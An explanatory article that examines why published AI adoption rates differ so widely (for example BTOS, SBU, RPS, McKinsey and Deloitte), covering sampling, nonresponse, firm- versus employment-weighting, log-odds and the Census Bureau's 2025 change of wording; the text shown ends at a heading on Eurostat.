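# How reliable are industry surveys of AI adoption as forecasting evidence?

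## What is an AI adoption survey, and what do forecasters want from it?

In an AI adoption survey, researchers ask firms, managers or workers whether they use artificial intelligence (AI). They then calculate an adoption rate, the share of firms or workers that counts as using it. Statistical offices, central banks, universities, consultancies and software vendors all run such surveys. Forecasters use the rates to project how fast AI will spread through the economy and how it will affect productivity, jobs and profits.

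Published adoption rates differ widely. At the end of 2025, the US Census Bureau's business survey put AI use at about 18% of American firms. Executives' answers to a November survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta implied that 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI. In a survey of individuals that same month, about 41% of workers said they used generative AI (the kind that produces text, images, audio or video in response to a prompt) for their jobs. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff note, compares these three estimates. McKinsey's summary of its own survey, *AI at work but not at scale* (2025), reports that 88% of respondents worldwide said their organisations use AI. All four figures can be right, because they describe different populations and use different definitions of AI use. But a forecaster who starts from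 the Census figure would conclude that about four in five US firms have yet to adopt AI, while one who starts from McKinsey's would conclude that the market is close to saturation.

### Who publishes the figures

Consultancies, vendors, investors and trade bodies publish industry surveys of AI adoption. McKinsey has published its survey since 2017, and Deloitte, another large consultancy, publishes a similar one, *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026). The US Chamber of Commerce, a trade body, reported in 2025 that 58% of the small businesses it surveyed used generative AI, a figure cited in the Brookings study *How are Americans using AI?* (2025).

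Statistical offices run official business surveys. The Census Bureau runs the Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS) every two weeks, with a sample of 1.2 million businesses. Eurostat coordinates the European counterpart in 32 countries. The European survey lists eight AI technologies and asks firms whether they use any of them, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026).

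Central banks also survey executives directly. The Atlanta Fed's *Survey of Business Uncertainty* (SBU) covers every US industry except agriculture and government, and received 1,032 responses to its AI questions in November 2025. The Richmond Fed's *How Might AI Change the Workplace?* (2026) uses 603 responses from The CFO Survey, a similar panel of finance chiefs.

Worker surveys ask workers about AI directly, rather than asking their employers. The best known is the Real-Time Population Survey (RPS), in which the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming have asked 5,000 to 6,000 US adults about generative AI every quarter since August 2024. The polling company Gallup runs another.

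Lastly, some companies publish records of what customers do. Ramp, a business-spending platform, counts a customer as an adopter in any month it pays for an AI product, and its index stood at 55.9% in September 2026. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026), a comparison by a technology investor, notes that the index can miss free tools and purchases made outside Ramp, and that a payment does not prove anyone used the product. AI developers also publish breakdowns of people's conversations with their chatbots.

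### Samples and weights

A survey's population is the group its results describe, such as all US businesses for BTOS. Its sampling frame is the list from which researchers draw respondents. The Brookings team, for example, put its questions to AmeriSpeak, a household panel that NORC at the University of Chicago recruits mainly from lists of postal addresses.

Since every address on those lists has a known chance of selection, AmeriSpeak yields a probability sample, and standard statistical theory can be used to calculate how far chance alone could move the result. The same calculation isn't justified for an opt-in sample like the RPS, because its members chose to join a panel or answer an open invitation. Bick, Blandin and Deming state in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* that the commercial panel they use, with about 15 million members, "is not a random sample". To compensate, they target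 invitations so that respondents match the population on gender, age, education, income and other traits. They also drop people who rush through the questions. Matching cannot correct for a trait that nobody matched on, and people who take online surveys may well be more willing than average to try a chatbot. This may help explain why the RPS rates are higher. In June 2025, 27 to 29% of AmeriSpeak's employed respondents said they used generative AI professionally, while the RPS rate for work was 31% in November 2024 and 41% a year later. Differences in wording and age range could also account for the gap.

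A probability sample can still have nonresponse bias, which arises when people who respond differ from those who don't. Brookings reports that 24.4% of the households AmeriSpeak approaches join, 82% of those stay, and 20 to 70% of members take part in a given study. A typical study therefore gets responses from about 4 to 14% of the households first approached. NORC adjusts the weights for this, but it can correct only for known differences between the households that respond and those that don't.

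Weighting matters even more in surveys of firms. A firm-weighted rate counts every firm equally. An employment-weighted rate counts each firm in proportion to its number of employees, so it measures the share of workers whose employer uses AI, whether or not the workers use it themselves. In the Census Bureau's 2018 Annual Business Survey, fewer than 6% of firms used AI-related technologies, but the employment-weighted rate was 18% because large firms were the most likely to use them.

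### Breadth, depth and log-odds

An adoption rate measures how many firms or workers use AI at all (breadth), not how much they use it in hours, tasks, business functions or spending (depth). In the November 2025 RPS, 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs, but only 12% did so daily. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) found the same pattern by task. More than 40% of job tasks are done with AI by at least a fifth of the workers who perform them, but fewer than 3% are done with AI by at least half.

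The rates are easier to compare as log-odds. The log-odds of an adoption rate *p* is the natural logarithm of *p*/(1−*p*), which is zero at 50%, about −1.5 at 18% and about 2 at 88%. If firms using AI are twice as likely as other firms to answer a questionnaire, the odds of adoption among respondents will be double the true odds, whatever the true rate. A true 5% will appear as 9.5%, a true 20% as 33%, and a true 80% as 89%. The error in these examples varies between about 4 and 13 percentage points, but in log-odds it is always ln 2, or about 0.69. Many survey biases behave roughly like this, so their effects can be added together on the log-odds scale.

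The scale also suits the way technologies spread, which is slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again near saturation. The simplest curve of that shape is the logistic, and in log-odds it becomes a straight line:

ln(*p*/(1−*p*)) = *a* + *bt*

Here *t* is time, *b* is the speed of adoption, and *a* is the starting position. A constant bias changes *a* but not *b*, so a survey can badly misstate how many firms use AI and still correctly measure how fast that number is rising.

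### Four things a forecaster may want

Forecasters turn to these sources for the present level of adoption, its growth, its depth, or its economic effect.

The level of adoption matters most to forecasters who build economic projections from the bottom up. In *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, Filippucci, Gal and colleagues at the OECD (2025) estimate AI's contribution to growth by multiplying three quantities: the productivity gain on a task when someone uses AI (30% in their baseline), the share of tasks exposed to AI, and the share of firms that adopt it. An error in the adoption rate therefore changes the estimate proportionally. In a sector with half its tasks exposed, the product is 2.7% at an adoption rate of 18%, and 13.2% at 88%. The economists wanted the share of firms that use AI systematically in core business functions, so they excluded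 casual uses such as drafting an occasional email. They took current rates from official statistics where they could and projected them along S-shaped curves, to between 30 and about 60% in 2034 for the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom and Germany. McKinsey's 88% for 2025 is already well above that range, and although it may be a fair answer to the question McKinsey asked, it would be the wrong input for this model.

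A source for the level of adoption has to match the population and definition in the forecast. Allen recommends BTOS for the share of US businesses using AI and the RPS for the share of the labour force using generative AI at work. He treats the SBU as a good upper bound on how many workers have access to AI tools through their employer.

To measure growth, forecasters instead need the publisher to ask the same question of the same kind of respondent each time. A change of question or method, called a series break, ruins the comparison. The table shows a year's change in three of the series from the opening puzzle. The log-odds column is calculated from the published rates.

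| Population | Period | Adoption rate | Change in points | Relative growth | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US firms (BTOS) | Year to September 2025 | 5.7% to 9.6% | 3.9 | 68% | 0.56 |
| US workers, generative AI at work (RPS) | Year to November 2025 | 31.0% to 40.7% | 9.7 | 31% | 0.42 |
| Organisations of McKinsey's respondents, worldwide | 2024 to 2025 | 78% to 88% | 10 | 13% | 0.73 |

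In relative terms, adoption grew five times as fast in the Census series as in McKinsey's. In log-odds, McKinsey's grew fastest, and the three growth rates are within a factor of two of one another. The Census comparison stops in September because the Bureau widened its question in November 2025. McKinsey also changed its definition in 2025, from having adopted AI to using it regularly, according to a footnote in its latest report, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026). If anything, the stricter wording should have lowered the later figure.

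An adoption series also becomes less useful for measuring growth as it nears 100%. McKinsey's rate reached 89% in 2026, and a one-point rise among fewer than 2,000 respondents is within ordinary sampling error, so forecasters can no longer learn much about growth from the headline figure.

Some forecasts concern how much people use AI, and a count of users is almost useless for these. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a standing panel of AI experts called LEAP, asks what percentage of US work hours generative AI will assist in 2030. A copy of the question on a prediction market, Manifold's *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030? [LEAP]*, will be settled by a future St. Louis Fed study or a similar one. The experts' forecast for 2025 was 4% of work hours, which no one could have guessed just from knowing the RPS finding that about 41% of workers used the technology on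 the job that year.

Economic effect is furthest from what adoption surveys measure. Forecasters in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) predicted labour force participation and growth in gross domestic product. The median respondent in each of the study's five groups expected annual growth of 2.5% by 2030, compared with a typical medium-run forecast of 2.0% from government agencies and private forecasters. To use an adoption rate in such a prediction, a forecaster has to assume how much users gain from AI. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, a regularly updated monitor, describes widespread adoption as "neither necessary nor sufficient for broader economic impact". McKinsey's results support this. Between 2025 and 2026, the share of respondents whose organisations were scaling AI, McKinsey's term for use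 that has moved past experiments and pilots, rose from 38 to 44%, but the share who credited AI with any contribution to earnings before interest and taxes (EBIT) stayed at about 37%.

### The Federal Reserve's review of 16 surveys

The usual starting point for comparing the surveys is *Measuring AI Uptake in the Workplace*, in which three Federal Reserve economists, Crane, Green and Soto (2025), reviewed 16 of them. They found that estimates of AI use at work ranged from about 5 to 40% as of mid-2024. Surveys of firms covered that whole range, while surveys of workers ranged from 20 to 40%, with much higher rates in occupations such as computer programming. The economists attributed part of the spread to differences in measurement, but put more emphasis on the rapid growth in every series with repeated observations.

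The distinction between level and growth still holds up well. The log-odds arithmetic suggests this is because surveys with different but stable biases will show different levels of adoption but the same direction of change. The range understates the disagreement, since McKinsey's figures for 2024 were 72% and then 78%. Agreement on growth is also weaker evidence if the biases change together. Allen suggests that employees and firms may have been reluctant to admit using generative AI soon after it became popular, because companies were worried about security. More recently, senior leaders may have felt pressure to report using it as a sign of efficiency. Such a shift would make the measured rise steeper in several surveys at once, though Allen says more research is needed to establish whether the effect is meaningful.

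Allen's note extends the review's comparison through 2025, using three surveys. The St. Louis Fed attributes much of the gap between firms' and workers' adoption rates to the wording of the Census question. New series also showed rapid growth at first. In regional surveys by the New York Fed (2025), the share of service firms using AI rose from 25% to 40% in the year to August 2025, and the share of manufacturers rose from 16% to 26%.

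By November 2026, surveys of US workers no longer agreed on whether generative AI use at work was rising. Of the three surveys the Stanford Digital Economy Lab follows, Gallup and the RPS show use still rising towards 50%, while the third, by Jonathan Hartley and colleagues, shows a decline.

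## Whose answers do the surveys count?

McKinsey's 89% for 2026 comes from 1,719 people in 97 countries who answered an online questionnaire between 4 May and 8 June. Tinkoff and colleagues describe them as representing the full range of regions, industries and company sizes. The sample includes every kind of company, but not in proportion to how many of each exist. Thirty-six per cent of respondents said they worked for organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion, whereas 95% of firms in the United States have fewer than 50 employees.

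The respondents were also mostly senior. McKinsey limited one question to people who use AI in their own jobs. Of these, 654 held top posts such as chief executive or finance chief, 424 were other executives or senior managers, 217 were midlevel managers and 195 were staff below that level. The first two groups made up nearly three-quarters of the total.

The same counts imply that 87% of the whole sample used AI personally at work. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) found a lower figure, 72%, among senior executives at nearly 6,000 American, British, German and Australian firms. Three central banks and a university had recruited those executives for general business surveys. Timing explains part of the difference, since they answered about six months before McKinsey's respondents and use was rising fast. In the British survey, the share of executives who never used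 AI in a working week fell from 45% to 25% in less than a year. McKinsey's sample may also lean towards people already interested in AI, which could explain the rest.

About a quarter of McKinsey's respondents worked in technology or professional services, which use AI heavily. In BTOS data from the end of 2025, 37% of firms in the information sector and 33% in professional services used AI, compared with 8% in accommodation and food, according to Allen.

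McKinsey weights the answers by each country's share of world GDP. This stops a small economy with many respondents from dominating the total, but it doesn't adjust for the mix of companies within each country. An American at a bank with 100,000 staff counts the same as an American at a firm of ten, so the 89% headline figure is neither firm-weighted nor employment-weighted. The GDP weights barely change that figure, which was 88.5% before weighting (1,521 of 1,719 respondents reported regular AI use).

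McKinsey says the weights adjust for differences in response rates, but it doesn't publish the rates. It also doesn't say where it found the respondents, how many people it invited, whether it paid them, or whether two people could answer for the same company. It does report that 552 respondents, nearly a third, had also completed the 2025 survey, and that their answers matched those of the full sample. These repeat respondents provide useful evidence about change from year to year, because a change in the same people's answers can't be caused by a change in who responded. They are little help in estimating the level of adoption, since a pool that over-represented AI users in 2025 would probably still do so in 2026.

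### Deloitte and IBM

The survey behind Deloitte's January 2026 report cannot yield an adoption rate, because every participating organisation already had at least one AI system in daily use. The sample was 3,235 leaders in 24 countries, from director level up to the board, half of them in IT and half in other parts of the business. Respondents also had to influence, make or help make decisions about AI, or manage its introduction. Deloitte says it wanted the view from organisations "on the leading edge of AI".

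Surveys of companies that already use AI can mislead when people quote the results without that condition. Deloitte reports that 34% of companies are starting to use AI to transform their business deeply, but this is a share of companies already using AI. A forecaster who wants a share of all companies has to multiply it by an adoption rate. If the 34% held for the 18% of American firms that used AI at the end of 2025, about 6% of all American firms would be starting to use AI this way. Even 6% is probably too high, because Deloitte chose companies that were ahead in AI, and the average user is unlikely to be as advanced.

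IBM surveys senior executives. For IBM Institute for Business Value's *Rewiring the C-suite* (2026), IBM and the forecasting company Oxford Economics surveyed 2,000 chief executives in 33 countries and territories between February and April 2026, and IBM also drew on conversations with its clients. *The 2026 CEO study* (2026), a summary of the results, reports that 76% of the organisations had a chief AI officer. Most businesses are too small to have such a post, so the sample is far from typical of companies in general. In a separate survey, IBM (2026) questioned another 2,000 executives, all responsible for decisions about IT, technology or AI.

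IBM and Deloitte seem to have filled their samples by quota, with recruiters inviting people until they had enough of each kind. Both IBM samples are exactly 2,000, and all 24 of Deloitte's country counts are multiples of five, from 1,200 in the United States down to 5 in Oman. If they did use quotas, the sample sizes don't show how many people declined, or whether those who declined were less interested in AI. Deloitte publishes no response rate, and it doesn't explain how it recruited respondents or whether it weighted their answers.

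### What fuller disclosure looks like

The SBU's organisers publish far more about how they find their executives. They bought lists of firms and contacts from Dun & Bradstreet, a business-information supplier, and sampled at random within each sector (Altig, Barrero and colleagues, 2022). At each firm they looked first for a senior finance officer, then for the chief executive or another senior manager if there was none. About 49% of the people they reached agreed to join, and about 45% of members responded in an average month, so each month's answers came from roughly 22% of the people reached.

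Altig and colleagues also report that the response rate was 31% among firms with fewer than five employees and 51% among those with 50 to 249, so readers can see that small firms were harder to keep, and allow for it. The Atlanta Fed has since switched to the contact database ZoomInfo. *Constructing a representative sample frame using commercial data providers* (Guynn, 2024) reports that the number of SBU responses rose by 80% in the 12 months to June 2024, after the switch.

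Recruiters for the SBU confirm each person's job and company by telephone, and the bank pays respondents nothing. Yotzov and colleagues consider this important because paid online surveys of people in scarce occupations attract impostors. They cite research by Chandler and Paolacci (2017) in which as many as 80% of respondents were impostors. That is an extreme case, and nothing suggests that the consultancies' samples are as bad, but readers cannot check. A screening question about AI would also give any paid panellist a reason to claim experience of it.

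### How selection changes a rate

A short formula shows how much it matters who answers. Suppose a share *p* of firms use AI. A fraction *a* of the users respond to a survey, along with a fraction *b* of the non-users. As shares of all firms, *pa* are users who respond and (1−*p*)*b* are non-users who respond. Dividing one by the other gives the odds of AI use among respondents:

observed odds = *pa* / ((1−*p*)*b*) = *r* × *p*/(1−*p*), where *r* = *a*/*b*

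A true adoption rate of 18% will appear as 31% if AI users are twice as likely as non-users to answer the survey, and as 40% if they are three times as likely.

The formula doesn't include the number of respondents. With *r* = 2 and 1,719 respondents, chance would typically move the result by up to two points either side of 31%. A sample a hundred times larger would cut that to a fifth of a point, but the result would still centre on 31% rather than the true figure.

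Selection can also build up in stages. AI users may be more likely than non-users to appear on the contact list, accept the invitation, and finish the questionnaire. The ratios multiply, so if users are 1.5 times as likely as non-users to pass each of these three stages, the overall *r* is about 3.4, and a true adoption rate of 18% would appear as 43% in the survey.

A high response rate limits how far nonresponse can distort a survey's adoption figure. *A.I. Adoption in America* (2024) uses the Census Bureau's 2018 survey of more than 850,000 firms, of which 69% responded. If 18% of the surveyed firms had used AI and all of them had replied, users would still have made up only 26% of respondents (18 divided by 69). With a 10% response rate, every respondent could have been a user, and when a publisher doesn't disclose the response rate, readers can't calculate a limit at all. BTOS also has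 a low response rate. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), the Census economists who analysed its recent AI questions, put it at around 10%, so the true adoption rate could be somewhat above or below the published one.

BTOS and the SBU have a different safeguard. Firms agree to answer regular questions about sales, employment and business conditions, and the AI questions are only one part of the survey, so a manager with no interest in AI has little reason to drop out because of them. McKinsey's survey is entirely about AI. If the invitation names the subject, a manager whose company does nothing with AI may well decide that the survey isn't meant for them.

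Still, this kind of selection cannot explain the whole disagreement. AI users would have to be 16 times as likely to answer as non-users to turn a true 18% into the SBU's 78%, and 37 times as likely to turn it into McKinsey's 89%. No plausible difference in enthusiasm is that large, so there must be other causes, of which firm size is the easiest to measure.

### Firm size and weighting

Allen attributes most of the variation between BTOS, the SBU and the RPS to what each survey samples and counts. The BTOS rate is weighted by firm, the SBU rate is weighted by employment, and the RPS samples people, many of whom work for large firms because those firms have so many of the jobs. Allen considers the gap between the SBU and the RPS fairly small once he compares similar technologies. The SBU implies that 54% of the labour force worked at firms using large language models, the systems behind chatbots,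 while 41% of workers in the RPS used generative AI for their jobs. The SBU figure should be higher because it counts everyone at a firm that uses the technology, including workers who don't use it themselves.

The gap with BTOS is much wider. The table shows Allen's breakdown of American firms and employment by firm size, and the mix of responses in the two business surveys. The last column adds BTOS adoption rates for October 2026, which the programmer Simon Willison calculated from the Census Bureau's data file as averages of six successive survey rounds (Willison 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The figure for the smallest firms combines four narrower size classes, whose rates range from 21.1% to 23.8%.

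| Employees | Share of US firms | Share of US employment | Share of BTOS responses | Share of SBU responses | Firms using AI, October 2026 (BTOS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–49 | 95.0% | 26.6% | 89.6% | 38.2% | about 23% |
| 50–99 | 2.6% | 7.6% | 5.1% | 14.9% | 27.9% |
| 100–249 | 1.5% | 9.7% | 3.2% | 19.5% | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 0.9% | 56.2% | 2.2% | 27.4% | 40.7% |

Fewer than one firm in a hundred has 250 employees or more, yet those firms employ over half of the workforce. Multiplying the adoption rates by the shares of firms gives the firm-weighted rate:

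0.950 × 23 + 0.026 × 27.9 + 0.015 × 33.5 + 0.009 × 40.7 ≈ 23%

Using the shares of employment instead gives the employment-weighted rate:

0.266 × 23 + 0.076 × 27.9 + 0.097 × 33.5 + 0.562 × 40.7 ≈ 34%

The same survey answers produce either 23% or 34%, depending on whether the forecaster is asking about firms or about the people who work in them.

Other calculations from Census data support these rates. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, by the consultancy Kent Applied, gives 24.6% of all businesses for the round ending on 4 October. That is slightly above 23%, as expected, because the 23% is an average over six rounds and adoption was rising. Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms* gives 19.8% overall for the round ending on 3 May, with 32% for firms with 100 to 249 employees and 37% for the largest class. All three are a little below the October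 figures.

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), by the Bureau's economists, reports that 18% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32% when weighted by employment. This 14-point gap is larger than the 11 points in the worked example, probably because the example treats a company with 300 employees the same as one with 300,000 and so misses higher adoption among the very largest. If the gap in log-odds was still the same in October, the employment-weighted rate would have been close to 40%.

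Weighting therefore explains a modest part of the disagreement. At the end of 2025, weighting by employment raised the Census rate from 18% to 32%, closing about a quarter of the gap with the SBU's 78%. It closes between a sixth and a quarter of the gap with McKinsey's 89%, depending on whether the October employment-weighted rate was 34% or 40%.

The SBU's own figures allow a more direct test. Yotzov and colleagues present the 78% simply as a share of US firms, but Allen identifies it as employment-weighted and notes that the rate was 69.4% when every firm in the sample counted equally. If those firms had used AI at the October 2026 BTOS rates for their size, the equal-weighted rate would have been 31%. The actual rate was more than twice that, and it was measured 11 months earlier. Executives in the SBU must therefore report AI use far more often than BTOS respondents at firms of similar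 size. Differences in industry, question wording and who answered the questions may contribute.

Growth in AI use, like its level, varies with firm size. The overall BTOS rate stayed between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). According to Digital Watch's summary of the release, use rose among firms with at least 20 employees but did not change significantly among smaller ones. Because the firm-weighted rate depends almost entirely on small firms, it will have understated how quickly AI was reaching the workplaces that employ most Americans.

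### What the respondent can know

A survey's results can depend on who answers for the firm, because a chief executive, an IT manager and a shop owner see different things. Yotzov and colleagues argue that senior executives have the best view of their own companies and good reasons to be well informed. Their evidence is that executives' forecasts of sales and employment match what later happens at their firms, and that the survey totals have tracked national output and jobs for a decade. This record is strong, but it concerns figures that finance chiefs handle every week. It doesn't show that executives know whether a team elsewhere in the firm uses a chatbot, which no accounting system records reliably.

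Executives' answers may also depend on whether they use AI themselves. Yotzov and colleagues found that chief executives used AI more often than finance chiefs and other senior managers did. A respondent who uses a chatbot at work knows that the firm has at least one user. The SBU's recruiters prefer finance officers, while McKinsey accepts people at any level, so respondents' own AI use may differ between the two samples even where the companies are alike.

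IT managers, who make up half of Deloitte's sample, know more about the systems the company has bought and approved than about tools that staff adopt for themselves. Surveys in 2023 and 2024 found that many employees used generative AI without the knowledge or approval of IT departments or management. Allen doubts that such hidden use still explains much of the gap between surveys, because so many executives now report using AI. Some of it seems to persist, though. In the Census results for the winter of 2025–26, workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, but only 18% of firms used it in a business function. So in at least 5% of firms, staff used AI but the firm did not count this as its own use.

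The owner of a five-person business can usually see everything that happens there, but may not think of a chatbot that drafts the occasional letter as something the business "uses". A large company, by contrast, can truthfully answer yes because of one department's project, even if most employees have never touched the technology. As Allen points out, size alone makes a large firm more likely to count as an adopter, regardless of how much AI contributes to its work.

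In the last four BTOS rounds of 2025, about 10 to 11% of respondents said they didn't know whether their business used AI. Counting them all as users would raise the rate from 18% to about 29%, while assuming they resembled the other respondents would raise it to 20%. McKinsey's sample includes hundreds of midlevel managers and ordinary employees. They are well placed to describe their own use of AI, but an employee of a multinational can only guess whether the company is scaling it across the whole organisation.

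### Pressure to report AI use

Respondents may also slant their answers. The pressure on senior leaders that Allen describes would most affect the people consultancies prefer to survey. Deloitte's respondents include managers who oversee AI projects, and when they answer a question about progress, they are in effect grading their own work.

The evidence for such a bias is indirect. Allen cites Yotzov and colleagues, who found that executives expect AI to cut employment at their firms by 0.7% over three years, while American employees expect it to raise employment by 0.5%. The difference could reflect executives' enthusiasm for AI, but they may also just know more about hiring plans. Executives eager to look advanced would probably also have claimed more use and more benefit than these did. They reported using AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and 89% saw no effect on productivity over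 the previous three years.

Pressure to claim AI use is also unlikely to explain the whole gap. Suppose the true employment-weighted rate at the end of 2025 was the Census Bureau's 32%. For false claims alone to raise it to 78%, executives would have had to falsely report AI use at firms employing two-thirds of all workers at non-using firms. Exaggeration on that scale is hard to believe, though a smaller amount could easily add several points. More likely, many of these executives were truthfully reporting minor uses that BTOS respondents left out.

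### The case for industry samples

Over-representing large companies is a fault only if the forecast is about all companies, and many forecasts are not. Someone projecting sales of business software, demand for computing power or the number of office workers with access to AI needs to know about big employers, but a rate that counts every firm equally gives those employers almost no influence. Large companies presumably also account for much of the spending on AI. In an average BTOS round at the end of 2025, only about 440 of some 20,000 responses came from firms with 250 employees or more. McKinsey had 595 respondents from organisations with revenue of at least $1 billion, and it could ask them about budgets, AI agents and operating costs in more detail than a short official questionnaire allows.

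Comparing similar companies also makes the industry figures look more plausible. Census Bureau economists found employment-weighted rates of 60 to 70% among very large firms in information, professional services and finance. The odds of adoption would have to rise about fourfold to get from 65% to McKinsey's 89%, compared with 37-fold from 18%. Half a year's growth, a looser definition and moderate selection could together account for a fourfold difference. The comparison favours McKinsey's figure, because most of its respondents worked for smaller organisations or in other industries. Even so, it suggests that 89% is a believable rate for large companies in sectors that use AI heavily, but a poor estimate for business in general.

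Industry samples are more dependable for comparisons within a single survey. If selection multiplies the odds by the same factor *r* for large and small companies, *r* cancels out when one group's odds are divided by the other's. In McKinsey's 2026 results, 54% of respondents at organisations with at least $1 billion in revenue reported scaling AI, compared with a third of those at smaller ones, so the odds were about 2.3 times as high. In the October BTOS figures, the odds of using AI at all were also about 2.3 times as high among firms with at least 250 employees as among those with fewer than 50. The closeness of the match is partly luck, because the two surveys measure different things and divide companies differently. But both show a similar lead for large companies, even though their estimates of how many companies use AI differ by more than 60 percentage points.

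## What counts as using AI?

Survey publishers define AI use differently, so two surveys could record different answers from the same person at the same company. Some count use in any part of the business, some count only use in making what the company sells, and some show respondents a list of technologies and count anyone who ticks at least one. McKinsey also asks whether the company is experimenting with AI, piloting it or scaling it.

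The table gives the main definitions, with a result for each. Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a research organisation in Washington, reports the older American rate, and Kent Applied reports the newer one. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) gives the European rate, and Tinkoff and colleagues give the other results.

| What counts | Survey | Result |
|---|---|---|
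| Use in producing goods or services, in the last two weeks | BTOS, 2023 to 2025 | 10% of US firms, September 2025 |
| Use in any business function, in the last two weeks | BTOS, since November 2025 | 25.0% of US firms, late October 2026 |
| Use of at least one of eight listed technologies | Eurostat | 20% of EU firms with 10 or more employees, early 2025 |
| Regular use in at least one business function | McKinsey, since 2025 | 89% of respondents' organisations, mid-2026 |
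| Piloting AI | McKinsey | 34% of organisations using AI, mid-2026 |
| Scaling AI | McKinsey | 44% of organisations using AI, mid-2026 |
| Scaling AI agents in at least one function | McKinsey | 40% of organisations with revenue of $1 billion or more and 22% of smaller ones, mid-2026 |

By agents, McKinsey means AI systems that can plan a piece of work and carry it out in several steps on their own.

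The time window matters too. Eurostat asks about current use without setting a period, while the Census Bureau's BTOS asks about the last two weeks. A firm that uses AI only to prepare its annual accounts could call itself a user in the European survey, but would have to answer no to BTOS in most two-week periods.

### Free chatbots and built-in AI

Suppose two employees at a small estate agency write property descriptions with a free chatbot, and the owner has never bought an AI tool. The RPS would count both employees as users. Ramp's index of business payments would miss them because nobody paid. Under the older Census definition, the owner could reasonably answer yes or no, since it isn't clear whether a property description is part of the service the agency sells. Under the newer definition, the owner should answer yes because marketing is a business function, provided the owner knows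 about the chatbot and thinks of it as something the business uses. Eurostat's list includes technologies that generate written language, which makes a yes more likely. McKinsey would count the agency if the use was regular, but respondents decide for themselves what "regular" means.

Such cases are common enough to change the totals. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports results from the AI supplement, a longer set of questions that the Census Bureau added to BTOS in the winter of 2025–26. Firms where workers used AI for their tasks accounted for 41% of employment, while firms that used AI in a business function accounted for 32%. Conversely, some firms had adopted AI even though none of their workers used it for tasks. A company whose website answers customers' questions automatically might be one example.

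AI built into other software is even harder to count. A bookkeeper may work every day with an accounting program that sorts invoices by machine learning and never think of it as AI. The newer Census definition counts the firm as a user, because accounting is a business function, but the respondent has to know what the software does to report it. Bick and colleagues note that workers may also not count the AI summaries above Google's search results, so they treat their own rates as a lower bound. In Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*, the company's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, warns that Ramp's payment records probably undercount businesses that get Google's Gemini at no extra cost with their office software.

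This is a problem for forecasts of adoption because the measured rate would rise if more respondents came to recognise the AI in their existing software, even if nothing at their firms had changed. As suppliers add AI to ordinary office programs, the rate under a definition that includes all of it will approach 100% through software updates, whether or not firms decide to adopt anything.

At the other extreme, some firms have built AI deeply into their work, but each still counts as one user in an adoption rate, just as the estate agency does. *From the firm- to the application-level* (Castellacci, 2026) describes how the accounting and consulting firm KPMG bought an AI assistant from the software company SAP and applied it to 200,000 pages of its own records of past software migrations. Coding errors fell by half, and consultants reported saving about 90 minutes a day.

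Castellacci proposes counting AI applications instead of firms and recording the purpose of each one. Only four of the 44 recent studies he reviewed did the latter. His approach would distinguish KPMG from the estate agency, and a count of applications can keep rising after nearly every firm has one. But the approach requires inventories that few companies publish. Castellacci's largest source, with 3,611 applications, covers US federal agencies, while his private-sector examples come from a World Economic Forum collection that can't be used to calculate a rate for firms in general.

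### The Census Bureau widens its question

From September 2023, the Census Bureau asked firms whether they had used AI "in producing goods or services" in the previous two weeks. The bureau's *Only 3.8% of Businesses Use AI to Produce Goods and Services* (2023) reported the first results, including a rate of 13.8% in the information sector. Two years later, the overall rate had risen to about 10%.

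By then the Bureau was preparing its second AI supplement. The Office of Management and Budget, which approves federal surveys, had required it to test the AI questions first, according to the Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey* filing. In such tests, interviewers ask people how they understood a question and why they answered as they did. Kharazian quotes the Bureau's findings on the main BTOS question. Some respondents thought it didn't apply to them because they didn't see their business as producing goods or services. Others first answered no but then described using AI in hiring, project management, accounting or research, or through tools in their existing software.

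The Bureau therefore replaced "producing goods or services" with "any of its business functions". It kept the two-week period and the same short list of examples: machine learning, natural language processing, virtual agents and voice recognition. According to the Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology*, the new wording went out on 17 November 2025, after a federal shutdown stopped collection from 1 October to 13 November. The first result with the new wording was 17.3%.

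A move from 10% to 17.3% multiplies the odds of AI use by about 1.9, a rise of 0.63 in log-odds. The old series rose by 0.56 in the whole year to September 2025. Some real growth must have occurred during the shutdown, but two months at the previous year's pace would account for only about a seventh of the jump, and the rest came from the change in wording. TechInformed reports that the Bureau considered the effect large enough to start a new time series.

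Large firms' answers changed the most. Among firms with at least 250 employees, Willison found that the rate rose from around 12% in September 2025 to around 30% in the first six-round average under the new wording. The odds roughly tripled for these firms, while they about doubled for all firms over the same period. Large companies probably have more marketing, finance and personnel work where they can use AI without involving the product. So the old wording understated the difference between large and small firms, and no single correction can join the two series for firms of every size.

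Both versions of the question have defenders. Goldschlag argues that a business that needs AI to produce what it sells uses it differently from one that has only automated customer service. Kharazian replies that a large part of American work happens in back offices, where he expects AI to raise productivity first. Ramp had spent nearly a year arguing that the official rate was too low, and Kharazian welcomed the change. But a Census economist he spoke to had opposed it because it meant giving up the ability to track growth from 2023.

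The U.S. Census Bureau has given two accounts of the original wording. In May 2026 it contrasted AI use in production with "simple tasks like drafting emails", which suggests that it had meant to exclude casual uses. But Bick and colleagues read its 2025 notice as saying that it had always wanted to capture AI use more broadly. They think the interviews support the narrower reading. How respondents understood the question matters more to a forecaster than what the Bureau intended, and the interviews show that respondents understood it in different ways.

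### Eurostat's list of eight technologies

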